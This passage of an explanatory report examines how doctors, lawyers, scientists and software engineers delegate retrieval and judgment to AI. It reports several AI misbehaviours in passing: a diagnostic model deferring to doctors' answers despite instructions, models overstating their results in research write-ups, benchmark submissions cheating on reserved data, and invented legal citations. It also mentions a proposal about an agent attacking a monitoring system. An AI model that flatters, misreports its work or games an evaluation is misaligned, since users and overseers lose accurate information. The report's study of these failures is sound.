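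Wu and colleagues found a similar problem without doctors involved. They had AI models revise or combine one another's plans, and the gains depended on a strong model doing the final review. In the trial, a doctor always did the final review, and the doctors were weaker than the leading models on this scoring system.

### Whether the doctor or the AI goes first

If doctors lose good advice partly because of how they consult the model, a different way of consulting it should help. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier trial that provides a baseline. In 2024, researchers gave 50 physicians up to six written cases to diagnose and let half of the physicians use a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided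 doctors.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), used the same cases and scoring but changed how doctors and AI worked together. They instructed GPT-4 to analyze each case, compare its analysis with the doctor's, and comment on where the two agreed and disagreed. Some of the 70 US doctors in the trial saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own. The others wrote their own answers first, pasted them into the chat with the case, and could then revise them.

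Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who saw it second scored 75% before seeing it and 82% after. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the assisted doctors' scores. So the doctors got most of the benefit that doctors in the 2024 trial had missed, which suggests that distrust wasn't the main obstacle in the earlier trial. The comparison is imperfect because doctors in the later trial had more experience with AI; only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in 2024.

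The conversations also show that doctors can take a lot from an AI system while saying little to it. Of the 43 doctors who gave their opinion first, 14 typed only the required case and answers, yet all 14 changed their answers after reading the AI's response. The AI may likewise have influenced doctors in Wu and colleagues' trial a good deal, even where their conversations were short.

The order made no significant difference to the overall score, but the trial was too small to detect a gap of three points. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did score 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a doctor would act on, although the plausible range is about 1 to 16 points.

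One reason may be that the AI deferred to the doctors. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, but 3% of the time when the AI had gone first. This happened despite instructions for the AI to ignore the doctor's answers when forming its own view. The radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed didn't have this problem, because their tools analyzed the image without access to the radiologist's opinion. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion from a chatbot should probably form a view first but not reveal it until the chatbot has answered.

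Doctors can defer to AI as well. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before making their own judgment. In Everett and colleagues' trial, deference would have raised the average score, because the AI usually did better than an unaided doctor. But it also made some answers worse. Among the doctors who judged cases before seeing the AI's opinion, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12.

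### When the suggestions are wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a trial in Pakistan that tested how doctors respond to bad advice. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in how to use language models and evaluate their output critically. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, along with ordinary references. The researchers gave half the doctors the original recommendations and inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for the other half.

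Doctors given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The share of cases in which the doctor's first-choice diagnosis was correct fell from 90.5% to 76.1%. The model, GPT-4o, is now old, but that matters little here because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

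According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Using it was voluntary, and their training had covered the risk of errors. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training doesn't prevent automation bias, but the trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

The trial's registration, as listed in Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, treats a larger gap in scores as a sign of stronger automation bias. But the gap reflects both the errors misleading some doctors and those doctors having good advice on only three cases instead of six. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't directly show whether bad advice was worse than none.

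A rough calculation suggests that flawed advice led doctors to give up correct answers they would have reached alone. If the doctors given flawed advice did as well as the others on the three cases where the advice was sound, they must have averaged about 62% on the three where it was flawed. Unaided doctors in the two American trials scored 74% and 75% on cases in a similar format. This comparison is only a hint, because the doctors and possibly the cases were different.

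The same habit could explain why doctors in one trial ignored good advice while doctors in another accepted bad advice. A doctor who reads the main conclusion of an AI answer and skims the rest will adopt a wrong diagnosis at the top and miss a useful follow-up test further down. The Pakistani trial scored diagnoses, where the main conclusion counts most, while Wu and colleagues scored long lists of actions, where the details count too. If this explanation is right, the suggestions that doctors left out should tend to come late in the model's answers, which researchers could check in the 222 conversations.

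## Lawyers: when the search itself invents sources

AI can fail at finding information as well as at judging it, as lawyers have publicly discovered. Arguments in court rely on precedents, earlier decisions that a judge must follow or may find persuasive. Lawyers cite them so that the judge can look them up. Searching for precedents is mostly retrieval, which professionals seem most willing to hand to AI. Yet since 2023, lawyers in many countries have cited decisions that AI invented.

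### How a model invents a case

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. Citations are easy to produce this way because their form hardly varies. A citation to a US federal decision gives two parties, a volume number, an abbreviated law report title, a page, a court and a year. If a suitable case appeared often enough in the model's training data, the most likely tokens may spell out the real citation. Otherwise, they still form something that looks like a citation, such as one for a plausible plaintiff suing an airline in a court that hears such disputes. A model without a search tool doesn't look anything up. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026), in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, attributes invented citations to a design that favors fluent text over factual accuracy.

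The first famous example was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions kept by the French legal researcher Damien Charlotin, they cited at least six decisions that did not exist. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly from a federal appeals court. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod notes that the citation for *Varghese* led to a different case, and that the lawyers' brief named one of her colleagues as a judge on the panel.

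When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, the plaintiff's lawyers submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases instead of correcting the record.

The judge attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his ruling as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two major US legal research services, then loaded the opinion into their databases, with links that led to other fake cases. They removed it within a few days. A research tool that answers only from such a database depends on the publisher to keep invented cases out.

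### When the case is real but the claim about it is wrong

Legal publishers have promoted source-grounded tools as the remedy. Because these tools search real decisions first, the cases they cite are much more likely to exist. But the model still predicts the words that describe each case, so it can get the outcome wrong or put quotation marks around its own paraphrase. Asking for arguments on one side probably makes these errors more likely, because the request calls for cases that favor that side, whether or not the search found any.

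In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes errors of this kind. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug crimes, and the trial judge counted his leadership role against him at sentencing. His lawyer, Steven Howe, appealed with a brief drafted by CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform. In it, Howe claimed the Sixth Circuit had reversed a similar decision in *United States v. Washington*. *Washington* is a real case, but the court had upheld the decision, and the sentence Howe quoted from the opinion isn't in it.

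The court didn't say whether CoCounsel searched for cases while drafting. Howe's staff had uploaded documents from the trial court and asked for a first draft, so the model may have described *Washington* from its training alone. Either way, the company that makes CoCounsel has the real *Washington* opinion. Howe, who said he had never been disciplined in 40 years of practice, spent six hours adding to the draft but failed to verify it properly. The court removed him from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and sent its opinion to the officials who consider discipline.

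A false statement about a real case is much harder to catch than an invented case, which anyone can expose by typing its citation into a free database. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that the real case passes KeyCite, Westlaw's citation checker, and may survive a quick skim because it concerns a related area of law. Howe also cited *United States v. Anthony*, and a lawyer who checked only who won would have approved the citation, because the court did rule for the defendant on a leadership role. But that ruling was based on a counting rule that had nothing to do with Farris's appeal, and the defendant in *Anthony* had admitted to directing others.

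Source-grounded tools therefore tend to remove the errors that are easiest to catch and leave the harder ones. Elrod observed that the problem is now often false quotations and statements of law attributed to real cases. The brief before her had 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations, including a claim that her court had reversed a penalty it had affirmed.

To save effort, some lawyers ask AI to do the checking too. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose law clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. Seven quotations in the filed brief were still invented or misrepresented. The judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. A second AI check can help, particularly if the system can open the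 real opinions, but this lawyer had just seen the tool's first draft fail and still didn't read the next one.

### What the court record counts and misses

Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. Charlotin's database generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, although Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged AI use. Most entries involve fake citations, but some involve invented arguments or exhibits.

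The total grew quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of 712 in late December 2025, with about 90% of the decisions written that year. The pace may now be slowing, as Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first part of the fourth. He credits the slowdown largely to better AI models and tools, and he doesn't think the total is very high, all things considered.

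The decline is probably smaller than it looks, because some cases enter the database late. The database held only 712 cases shortly before 2026. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, it now has 944 cases from before 2026, so Charlotin must have added about 230 of them afterward. He will presumably add more from recent quarters too. But lawyers' use of AI has been growing, so errors per AI-assisted filing may be falling faster than the number of cases.

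Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so the database can't provide an error rate. It also leaves out fake citations that no one caught or that a court noticed but didn't write about, and contracts and advice that never reach a judge. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. Opposing lawyers have the strongest reason to catch a fake citation, since exposing one helps their client, but the ABA Journal reports that judges have admonished some of them for failing to identify and report fakes.

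Many of the people in the database aren't professionals. About 60% of the 1,058 US cases recorded by early June 2026 involved people representing themselves, according to UNC Law Library. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examines the lawyers in 114 US cases from June 2023 to October 2025. About 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. These lawyers may have less money for research subscriptions and fewer colleagues to check their work, but larger firms may make the same errors and catch them before filing.

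Only 34 of the 114 cases identified the AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, Westlaw's tools in six and Lexis's in three, so lawyers with access to specialized tools have angered judges too. ChatGPT's higher count doesn't show that it is riskier, because more lawyers may have been using it.

A lawyer may rely on a chatbot's answer while doing what feels like an ordinary search. A Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) describes a senior prosecutor in England who cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search. Someone who has decided to use AI only to find information can make this mistake while keeping to that decision.

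### Research tools against lawyers

Accuracy tests can measure error rates, which court records can't. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* summarizes two early studies. In the first, general-purpose chatbots hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries. In the second, Varun Magesh and colleagues put more than 200 questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. By that standard, the specialized tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, although their makers had advertised them as avoiding or eliminating the problem.

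The two studies used different questions, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but searching real sources seems to have helped a lot without making the answers safe to file unchecked. These figures are out of date, because Magesh and colleagues released their results in 2024 and both the models and the products have changed since. The Sixth Circuit still cited the study in *Farris* two years later.

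*VLAIR*, a study by Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems, compares newer tools with lawyers. Several large law firms contributed 200 questions about US law and reference answers. In July 2025, Vals AI put the questions to ChatGPT and three specialized products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). Practicing lawyers with legal research experience answered the same questions within two weeks and could use any resources except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing where it came from. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and suitability for a client 10%.

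The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. All four products beat the lawyers on each of the three measures, including the quality of their sources. The lawyers took 25 minutes, the specialized tools took less than five, and ChatGPT took almost no time, according to Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine*.

The lawyers' score partly reflects how they write. Their answers were shorter and often earned only partial credit because they left out something in the reference answer. The lawyers also received fewer zeros than the AI products. The scoring in Wu and colleagues' trial of doctors' treatment plans had the same problem. An average score also doesn't show how often a tool invented a case, which a judge would treat far more seriously than a weak but genuine source.

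The study's comparison of individual questions is harder to accept. Vals AI reports that the AI products outscored the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers led by an average of 9 points on the questions where they did better. Those margins imply an overall gap of about 21 points, but the actual gap was between 5 and 9. Vals AI may have calculated the margins differently, but the overall scores are safer to use.

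Companies could also withdraw from the study before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Vendors that expect to do badly have good reason to withdraw, so the products in the published results probably look better than the market as a whole. Neither Westlaw's nor Lexis's tools appear in the results, so the study can't show whether the products that Stanford tested have improved. Vals AI also has a customer relationship with at least one of the companies it evaluated.

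The lawyers still did better on four of the ten types of question. Vals AI suggests they had an advantage when a question required them to understand context more deeply, compare several jurisdictions or use judgment to synthesize material. This somewhat supports letting AI find the law and having people apply it. But the AI systems are told which jurisdiction to search, and the test allows no follow-up questions, so it doesn't reproduce how a lawyer would normally use them.

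Finding information can also be harder for AI than judging it. *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (Artificial Lawyer, 2025) describes an earlier Vals study in which lawyers scored 70.1% on research in EDGAR, the US government's database of company filings, and the only AI tool tested scored 55.2%. The task took several searches, each depending on what the last one had found. Both studies predate the agents of 2026, which are much better at long tasks of this kind, so the lawyers' lead in EDGAR research is unlikely to have lasted.

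### Whether lawyers trust the answer or the citation

Lawyers say they prefer AI that works from legal sources. LexisNexis' *Scaling up* reports on a mid-2026 survey of 543 UK legal professionals, of whom 94% used AI. Eighty-one percent felt more comfortable with tools grounded in legal sources, up from 70% a year earlier and 65% at the start of 2024. LexisNexis sells such tools, so it benefits from this finding. The answers are also only comparative, so a lawyer could be more comfortable with a grounded tool than an ungrounded one without trusting either very much.

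In the same survey, the share of respondents concerned about inaccurate or fabricated output rose from 57% to 83%. LexisNexis takes this to mean that lawyers doubt the quality of the underlying sources, an interpretation that favors its business of selling access to a large collection of legal sources. *Farris* suggests another interpretation, because the AI draft in that case misdescribed genuine decisions of the court itself.

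Lawyers use the tools despite their worry, and many use the kind they say they find less comfortable. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites an industry report in which most legal professionals used general-purpose AI at work. Of the 22 legal professionals interviewed for *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (Swoopes, Gu and Glassman, 2025), 20 used commercial assistants such as ChatGPT and 17 used research platforms such as Westlaw. The general assistants may be cheaper or already open on the screen.

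The preference for grounded tools has some basis, but that basis may not be accuracy. In the Vals study, the three legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, and scored six points higher on the quality of their sources. A lawyer who chose a legal product over ChatGPT in mid-2025 would have gotten better citations, which make an answer easier to check, but no better chance of a correct answer. That advantage would disappear if the lawyer took the better citations as a sign that the answer was right and skipped the check.

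Experiments show that people can respond to an AI model's accuracy when they have enough chances to observe it. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), participants estimated the jail time in 20 criminal cases with advice from a model. Some got an accurate model and others an inaccurate one, and the researchers also varied whether its explanations sounded human. People trusted the accurate model significantly more, and their stated trust in it rose over time. Human-like explanations increased trust in the accurate model but had no general effect, so they didn't make up for bad advice.

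That is encouraging, but the study tested numerical judgments, and its abstract doesn't describe the participants as lawyers. An estimate of 40 years for a minor theft is obviously wrong, but a lawyer who never opens *Washington* has no sign that the tool's account of it is false. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) adds that earlier experiments mostly used simple cues or fixed explanations. A conversation can reveal more about an adviser's competence, but it also leaves more room for rhetoric and appeals to authority.

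The closest evidence on the look of a citation comes from Feng and colleagues' study, in which physicians rated OpenEvidence's accuracy more favorably when they could see its sources, although the answers were the same. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study that hints at something similar in law. Two legally trained employees reviewed AI summaries of complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. Highlighting the words in the original text that had most influenced the model cut the average review from 148 seconds to 83, and the employees said it made them trust the summaries more. But the highlighting didn't show whether a summary was right, and two people are far too few to draw a firm conclusion.

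Nielsen and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 206 law students, who had to find passages in a complaint and judge its quality. Students with AI highlighting finished about 30% faster than those without AI, with no measurable loss in the quality of their work. A one-sentence AI summary made no difference to speed or quality, and students given both were slower than those given only highlighting. Highlighting leaves the original words in front of the reader, so checking them takes no extra step. To check a citation, a lawyer has to open the case and find the passage, which Howe and the lawyers in *Mata* didn't do.

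## Scientists: handing over literature review, keeping hypotheses

Scientists say they use AI mainly to review literature, write and debug code, and draft manuscripts, but develop the ideas themselves. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic (2025), in which the company that makes Claude interviewed 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, about their use of AI. The scientists said that in many cases AI could not yet handle the core of their research, such as forming hypotheses and experimenting. Trust and reliability were the main barrier in 79% of their interviews, while the technical limits of current systems came up in 27%. Even so, 91% of them wanted more help from AI.

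Much of this distrust was about the effort of checking AI's output. A mathematician said that checking took about as much time as the AI saved. An information security researcher said that having to confirm every detail defeats the purpose of using an AI agent. A chemical engineer raised a problem more directly related to judgment, saying that AI panders to its users and changes its answer when they rephrase the question.

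Other reasons had little to do with trust. A microbiologist described working with a bacterial strain whose cells had to reach particular colors before each step, and said people have to see the colors to understand them. A mechanical engineer thought AI was good at designing experiments, but said the ideal design often didn't fit the available money, time or specimens. So a scientist who keeps experiments away from AI may not think its judgment is poor.

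### How the interviews worked

Claude interviewed each person in writing for 10 to 15 minutes. Anthropic's researchers had given it their goals and hypotheses for each group and edited the interview plan it drafted. A researcher then analyzed the transcripts with Claude's help, and a separate AI tool grouped the answers into themes and counted how many people raised each one.

The interview goals for scientists included learning about "trust levels, and barriers to adoption". Claude probably asked most of them about trust, so the 79% may be higher than it would have been if they had raised concerns unprompted. The scientists also knew that an AI was interviewing them about AI, which could have made them more polite about it or more guarded.

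Anthropic recruited the participants through crowdwork platforms, where people do small online tasks for pay. All of them had another main job, but scientists who sign up for such work may be more comfortable with technology than their colleagues, and few are likely to run large laboratories. The sample also included few scientists from any one field. Physicists and chemists, the largest groups, each made up 9%, or about 11 people.

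Anthropic also sells AI to scientists, so it benefits from the finding that nearly all of them want more help from it. The finding that they don't trust AI with core research is less flattering, and Anthropic published the transcripts so others can check the analysis. But in its summary, Anthropic claims that scientists "uniformly" wanted AI that could generate hypotheses and design experiments, and the detailed results don't support this. Nine percent didn't ask for more help, and roughly a third mainly wanted help with writing.

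### What people report and what the logs show

Another part of the study shows how hard it is to learn about behavior from interviews. Anthropic distinguishes augmentation, in which AI works on a task with the user, from automation, in which AI does the task directly. Of the 1,000 people in its general sample, 65% described their use as mainly augmentation and 35% as mainly automation. In an earlier analysis of conversations with Claude, 47% of tasks were augmentation and 49% were automation, with the rest unclassified.

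Anthropic offers several explanations. The people it interviewed may differ from typical Claude users, or may use other companies' tools for some tasks. Users may rework Claude's answers after the chat ends, so their work looks more automated in the logs than it is. People may also describe their habits inaccurately, perhaps because working with AI feels more collaborative than it looks in the transcript.

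The interview figures also count people, while the log figures count tasks. If everyone used AI collaboratively for 55% of their tasks, all of them could truthfully say they mainly collaborate with it, and the logs would still show 45% automation. Some of the gap could therefore remain even if everyone described their work accurately.

Neither measure shows whether people delegate retrieval or judgment. A chemist who has Claude summarize ten papers has automated retrieval, while one who talks through a hypothesis with Claude for an hour is augmenting but may be relying heavily on its judgment. The comparison also leaves out the scientists, so their actual use of AI could differ in either direction from what they told the interviewer.

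### Choosing between research proposals

How good AI is at the work scientists keep for themselves depends partly on who judges it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses expert opinion in a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. One proposal would test whether an AI agent gets better at attacking a monitoring system if it can notice delays and other traces of the monitoring.

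Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark uses only the 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart after discussion, with strong confidence in both scores.

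Guessing would pick the researcher's favorite 50% of the time, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time. To estimate how well a person would do, Baig et al. compared the researcher's choices with scores from the two colleagues who had discussed the same proposals separately. The scores agreed with the researcher's choices 77% of the time.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points either way. The team tested 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed at random, the best would have scored just under 60% on average. Fable 5's 60% probably wasn't just luck, because its score rose from 48% as it spent more effort on reasoning. No other model did clearly better than chance. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* that two newer models had scored near chance and a third below it.

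This supports the scientists' caution, but less strongly than it first appears. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model gets a pair "wrong" by disagreeing with one researcher's opinion. Before their discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. The 77% comes from people who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, which the models had no chance to do. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, but the most common cause was different expectations about how AI systems and research techniques would behave, which nobody can settle without running the research.

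The models also gave too much weight to the question each proposal was meant to answer, a mistake that may be easy to fix. The rubric asked the researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, and the models saw the same rubric. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, which is much worse than guessing. When the team hid the question, the models did 17 points better on those 18 pairs.

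### When results decide who is right

AI has done much better where an experiment can settle the question. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests models on eight problems in AI research, such as choosing the data to train a language model on. The model describes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model uses that result to design the next one. This continues for up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. Every model works with the same coding agent, so a better score should reflect better experiments.

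Twenty-four human experts worked on the problems under the same rules, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The researchers compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best human attempt at each problem. Claude needed less than half as much computing time to reach the same result (2.3 times the efficiency, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt.

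Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found something similar in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents invent training methods to reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy in models, using public benchmarks to score each method. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start with didn't improve the results.

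So a model can now design some experiments better than experts can, and experimental design is one of the tasks scientists told Anthropic they were keeping for themselves. But AI research is unusually well suited to AI because its experiments are computer programs. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily verified results. A biologist who waits months for each result has far fewer chances to learn from a bad experiment.

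A measurable goal doesn't guarantee success either. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) reports that two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Anyone who relied on the write-ups without checking the measurements would have overrated the work.

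*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people can give tasks with an easily verified score even to an AI system they don't trust, but still have to decide which scores are worth raising. The first claim needs qualifying, because a system can raise a score by cheating. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor search for submissions that broke the rules, then confirmed the flagged ones by hand. A third of the rule-breaking submissions had trained on data reserved for checking the results. The auditor found no cheating in the leading models' final submissions.

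A political science experiment tested AI models both on designing a study and on deciding what to study. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Graders compared each proposal with a condensed version of a highly cited paper by James Snyder, a leading political economist, without knowing which was which. Almost all the models released in 2026 beat Snyder's published designs, while GPT-4 did so only 9% of the time. But the graders mostly thought they would learn more from Snyder's questions.

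The human graders disagreed about which questions were better, so this is weaker support than it looks for scientists who keep hypotheses for themselves. Hall and Myers are unsure whether the models have yet to learn what makes a political question important or whether the field has no stable standard for them to learn. If there is no such standard, scientists may still choose their own questions because they want to, but no test could show that they choose better than a model would.

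### Why mathematicians can accept a proof from a model they don't trust

Mathematicians can settle whether a result is right without trusting its author. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). The Xena Project, in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), reports that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

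Lean is a programming language and proof checker for mathematics. A person or machine writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms or from something already proved. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

When a proof assistant's kernel checks a proof, a reader doesn't need to know why the model tried a particular approach or whether its ideas are usually good. A valid proof is still valid if the model made a thousand bad guesses first. The mathematician in Anthropic's interviews who spent as much time checking AI output as it saved could leave most of that checking to the kernel. Doctors have no equivalent, because no program can confirm that a drug is the right choice for a patient.

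OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Human readers easily miss a wrong sign in a long calculation, but a proof that depends on that error won't pass in Lean. About 55% of the papers came without code, so somebody still has to read their arguments closely or take them on trust.

Even a checked proof leaves some judgments to people. The kernel confirms that the proof establishes the theorem as written in Lean, which may not be the theorem mathematicians care about. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0. Someone who forgets this when translating a problem can end up with a valid proof of an easier statement. An expert has to read the definitions and the final statement, although these are usually much shorter than the proof.

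The kernel also doesn't check whether a theorem is interesting. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore didn't have to decide which questions were worth asking. A valid proof may also repeat an argument published years ago. To check for this, a mathematician has to search the literature, which is supposed to be the easy task to hand over to AI.

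### Good proofs with poor citations

In one recent test, AI systems were better at proving theorems than at citing earlier work. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems whose known solutions were at most 12 pages long. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts graded the anonymous answers on correctness, clarity and whether they credited earlier work.

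GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, but the experts found the citations adequate in only four of its ten answers. ProofCouncil, a more elaborate system built on the same model, solved nine and cited adequately in seven, but cost $1,888 compared with GPT-6 Astra's $36. The citations were substantially better than in earlier rounds, but both systems were still better at solving the problems than at citing the literature, the opposite of what a scientist would assume if they trusted AI to find the literature but not to do the hard thinking.

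"Adequate" here is a higher standard than "real". A citation can be real and support its sentence while the answer leaves out the paper where the key idea first appeared. That omission is as hard to notice as a trial missing from a medical summary.

Scientists, like lawyers, worry about invented citations. Silverchair, a technology vendor for academic publishers, interviewed researchers in one specialized scientific field, from PhD students to senior faculty. Most brought up fabricated references unprompted. An AI tool had referred one researcher to a nonexistent 2020 paper by their own supervisor. Another said that when she searched for a suspicious reference, the search engine's AI summary increasingly presented it as real. Some invented papers now appear in the reference lists of published papers, which helps them look genuine to the next person who checks.

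These researchers found AI useful for getting into an unfamiliar field, particularly when they didn't yet know the right search terms, but unreliable for finding a specific figure such as an evaporation temperature. Nearly all had tried only free tools, general chatbots or whatever their institution provided. Silverchair concludes that they are judging AI by its weakest form. That conclusion favors publishers, who own the full text that a better tool would need, but it is plausible. If it is right, some of the researchers' distrust doesn't apply to the best tools.

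### The weighing inside a literature review

Even with perfect citations, a literature review involves judgment, because someone has to read the methods and decide how much weight each result deserves. Suppose 12 papers report that a compound slows tumors in mice and two report no effect. A summary that gives the count as 12 to 2 is accurate, but if most of the 12 studies used few animals and came from the same laboratory, while the other two were large and careful, a good reviewer would probably side with the two.

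Early users of Claude Science, a research assistant that Anthropic announced in June 2026, found it weak at judging the quality of papers. In *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, Jerome Lecoq of the Allen Institute, a research center in Seattle, said it produces literature reviews much faster than people do, covers far more papers and records where it found each fact. It also made occasional mistakes and couldn't read papers behind paywalls. Lecoq could get it to assess papers' quality to some extent, but thought this needed more work. He thought scientists learn to question data in a way that AI hasn't fully grasped.

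Deciding what to read takes judgment too. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to 2025, had them write proposals, and compared these with what researchers in the same areas published in 2026. The agents matched the researchers on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches and well short in the literature they cited. The comparison is strict, because a good idea that nobody pursued in 2026 counts as a miss. Even so, the gap in cited literature is a reason to doubt that choosing sources is a mechanical task scientists can safely hand over.

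Scientists usually form hypotheses from their sense of what the field has established and where the gaps are, so a scientist who delegates the literature review to AI also gives up some control over the hypothesis. If the AI has treated a shaky result as settled, the scientist may never question it and may design a new experiment that depends on it.

The tools are also starting to suggest what to do next. Stephen Francis, a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Francisco, uses Claude Science in research on brain cancer. After searching obscure databases for evidence supporting his team's genetic findings, the tool suggested further analyses and gave referenced reasons for each. Francis told Mackenzie that the list very often includes the top three ideas he already had, plus a couple he hadn't thought of. Like the doctors who began by looking up facts on OpenEvidence, he went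 from a search to a recommendation within one tool. Some of its ideas are dead ends, but Francis considers these a normal part of science and says the tool helps his team get through them much faster.

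## Software engineers: handing over decisions as models improve

Software engineers have handed more of their work to AI than doctors, lawyers or scientists have, so they offer the best evidence on whether people still keep judgment for themselves as models improve. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions AI agents took through Anthropic's public programming interface in late 2025 and early 2026. An agent is an AI system that can use tools to act, such as by editing files or running programs. No other field accounted for more than a few percent of actions. Coding takes many small actions, which inflates its share, but the lead is still large.

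### From looking up a command to approving a change

Suppose a programmer has to make a clinic's booking system send patients a reminder by text the day before an appointment. She looks up which commands a messaging service accepts and what details each one needs, such as a phone number in a certain format. This is retrieval, because the answer is already in the documentation.

She then writes a function, a short piece of code that takes an appointment and sends the right message at the right time. Writing it doesn't fit neatly into either retrieval or judgment. The code is new and involves small choices, but she can test it on a few made-up appointments and see within seconds whether the messages are right.

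She also has to choose a design. If the messaging service fails halfway through the list, the system could try again and risk texting some patients twice, or give up and leave others without a reminder. Choosing between these takes judgment, and a bad choice may not cause problems until the clinic has ten times as many patients.

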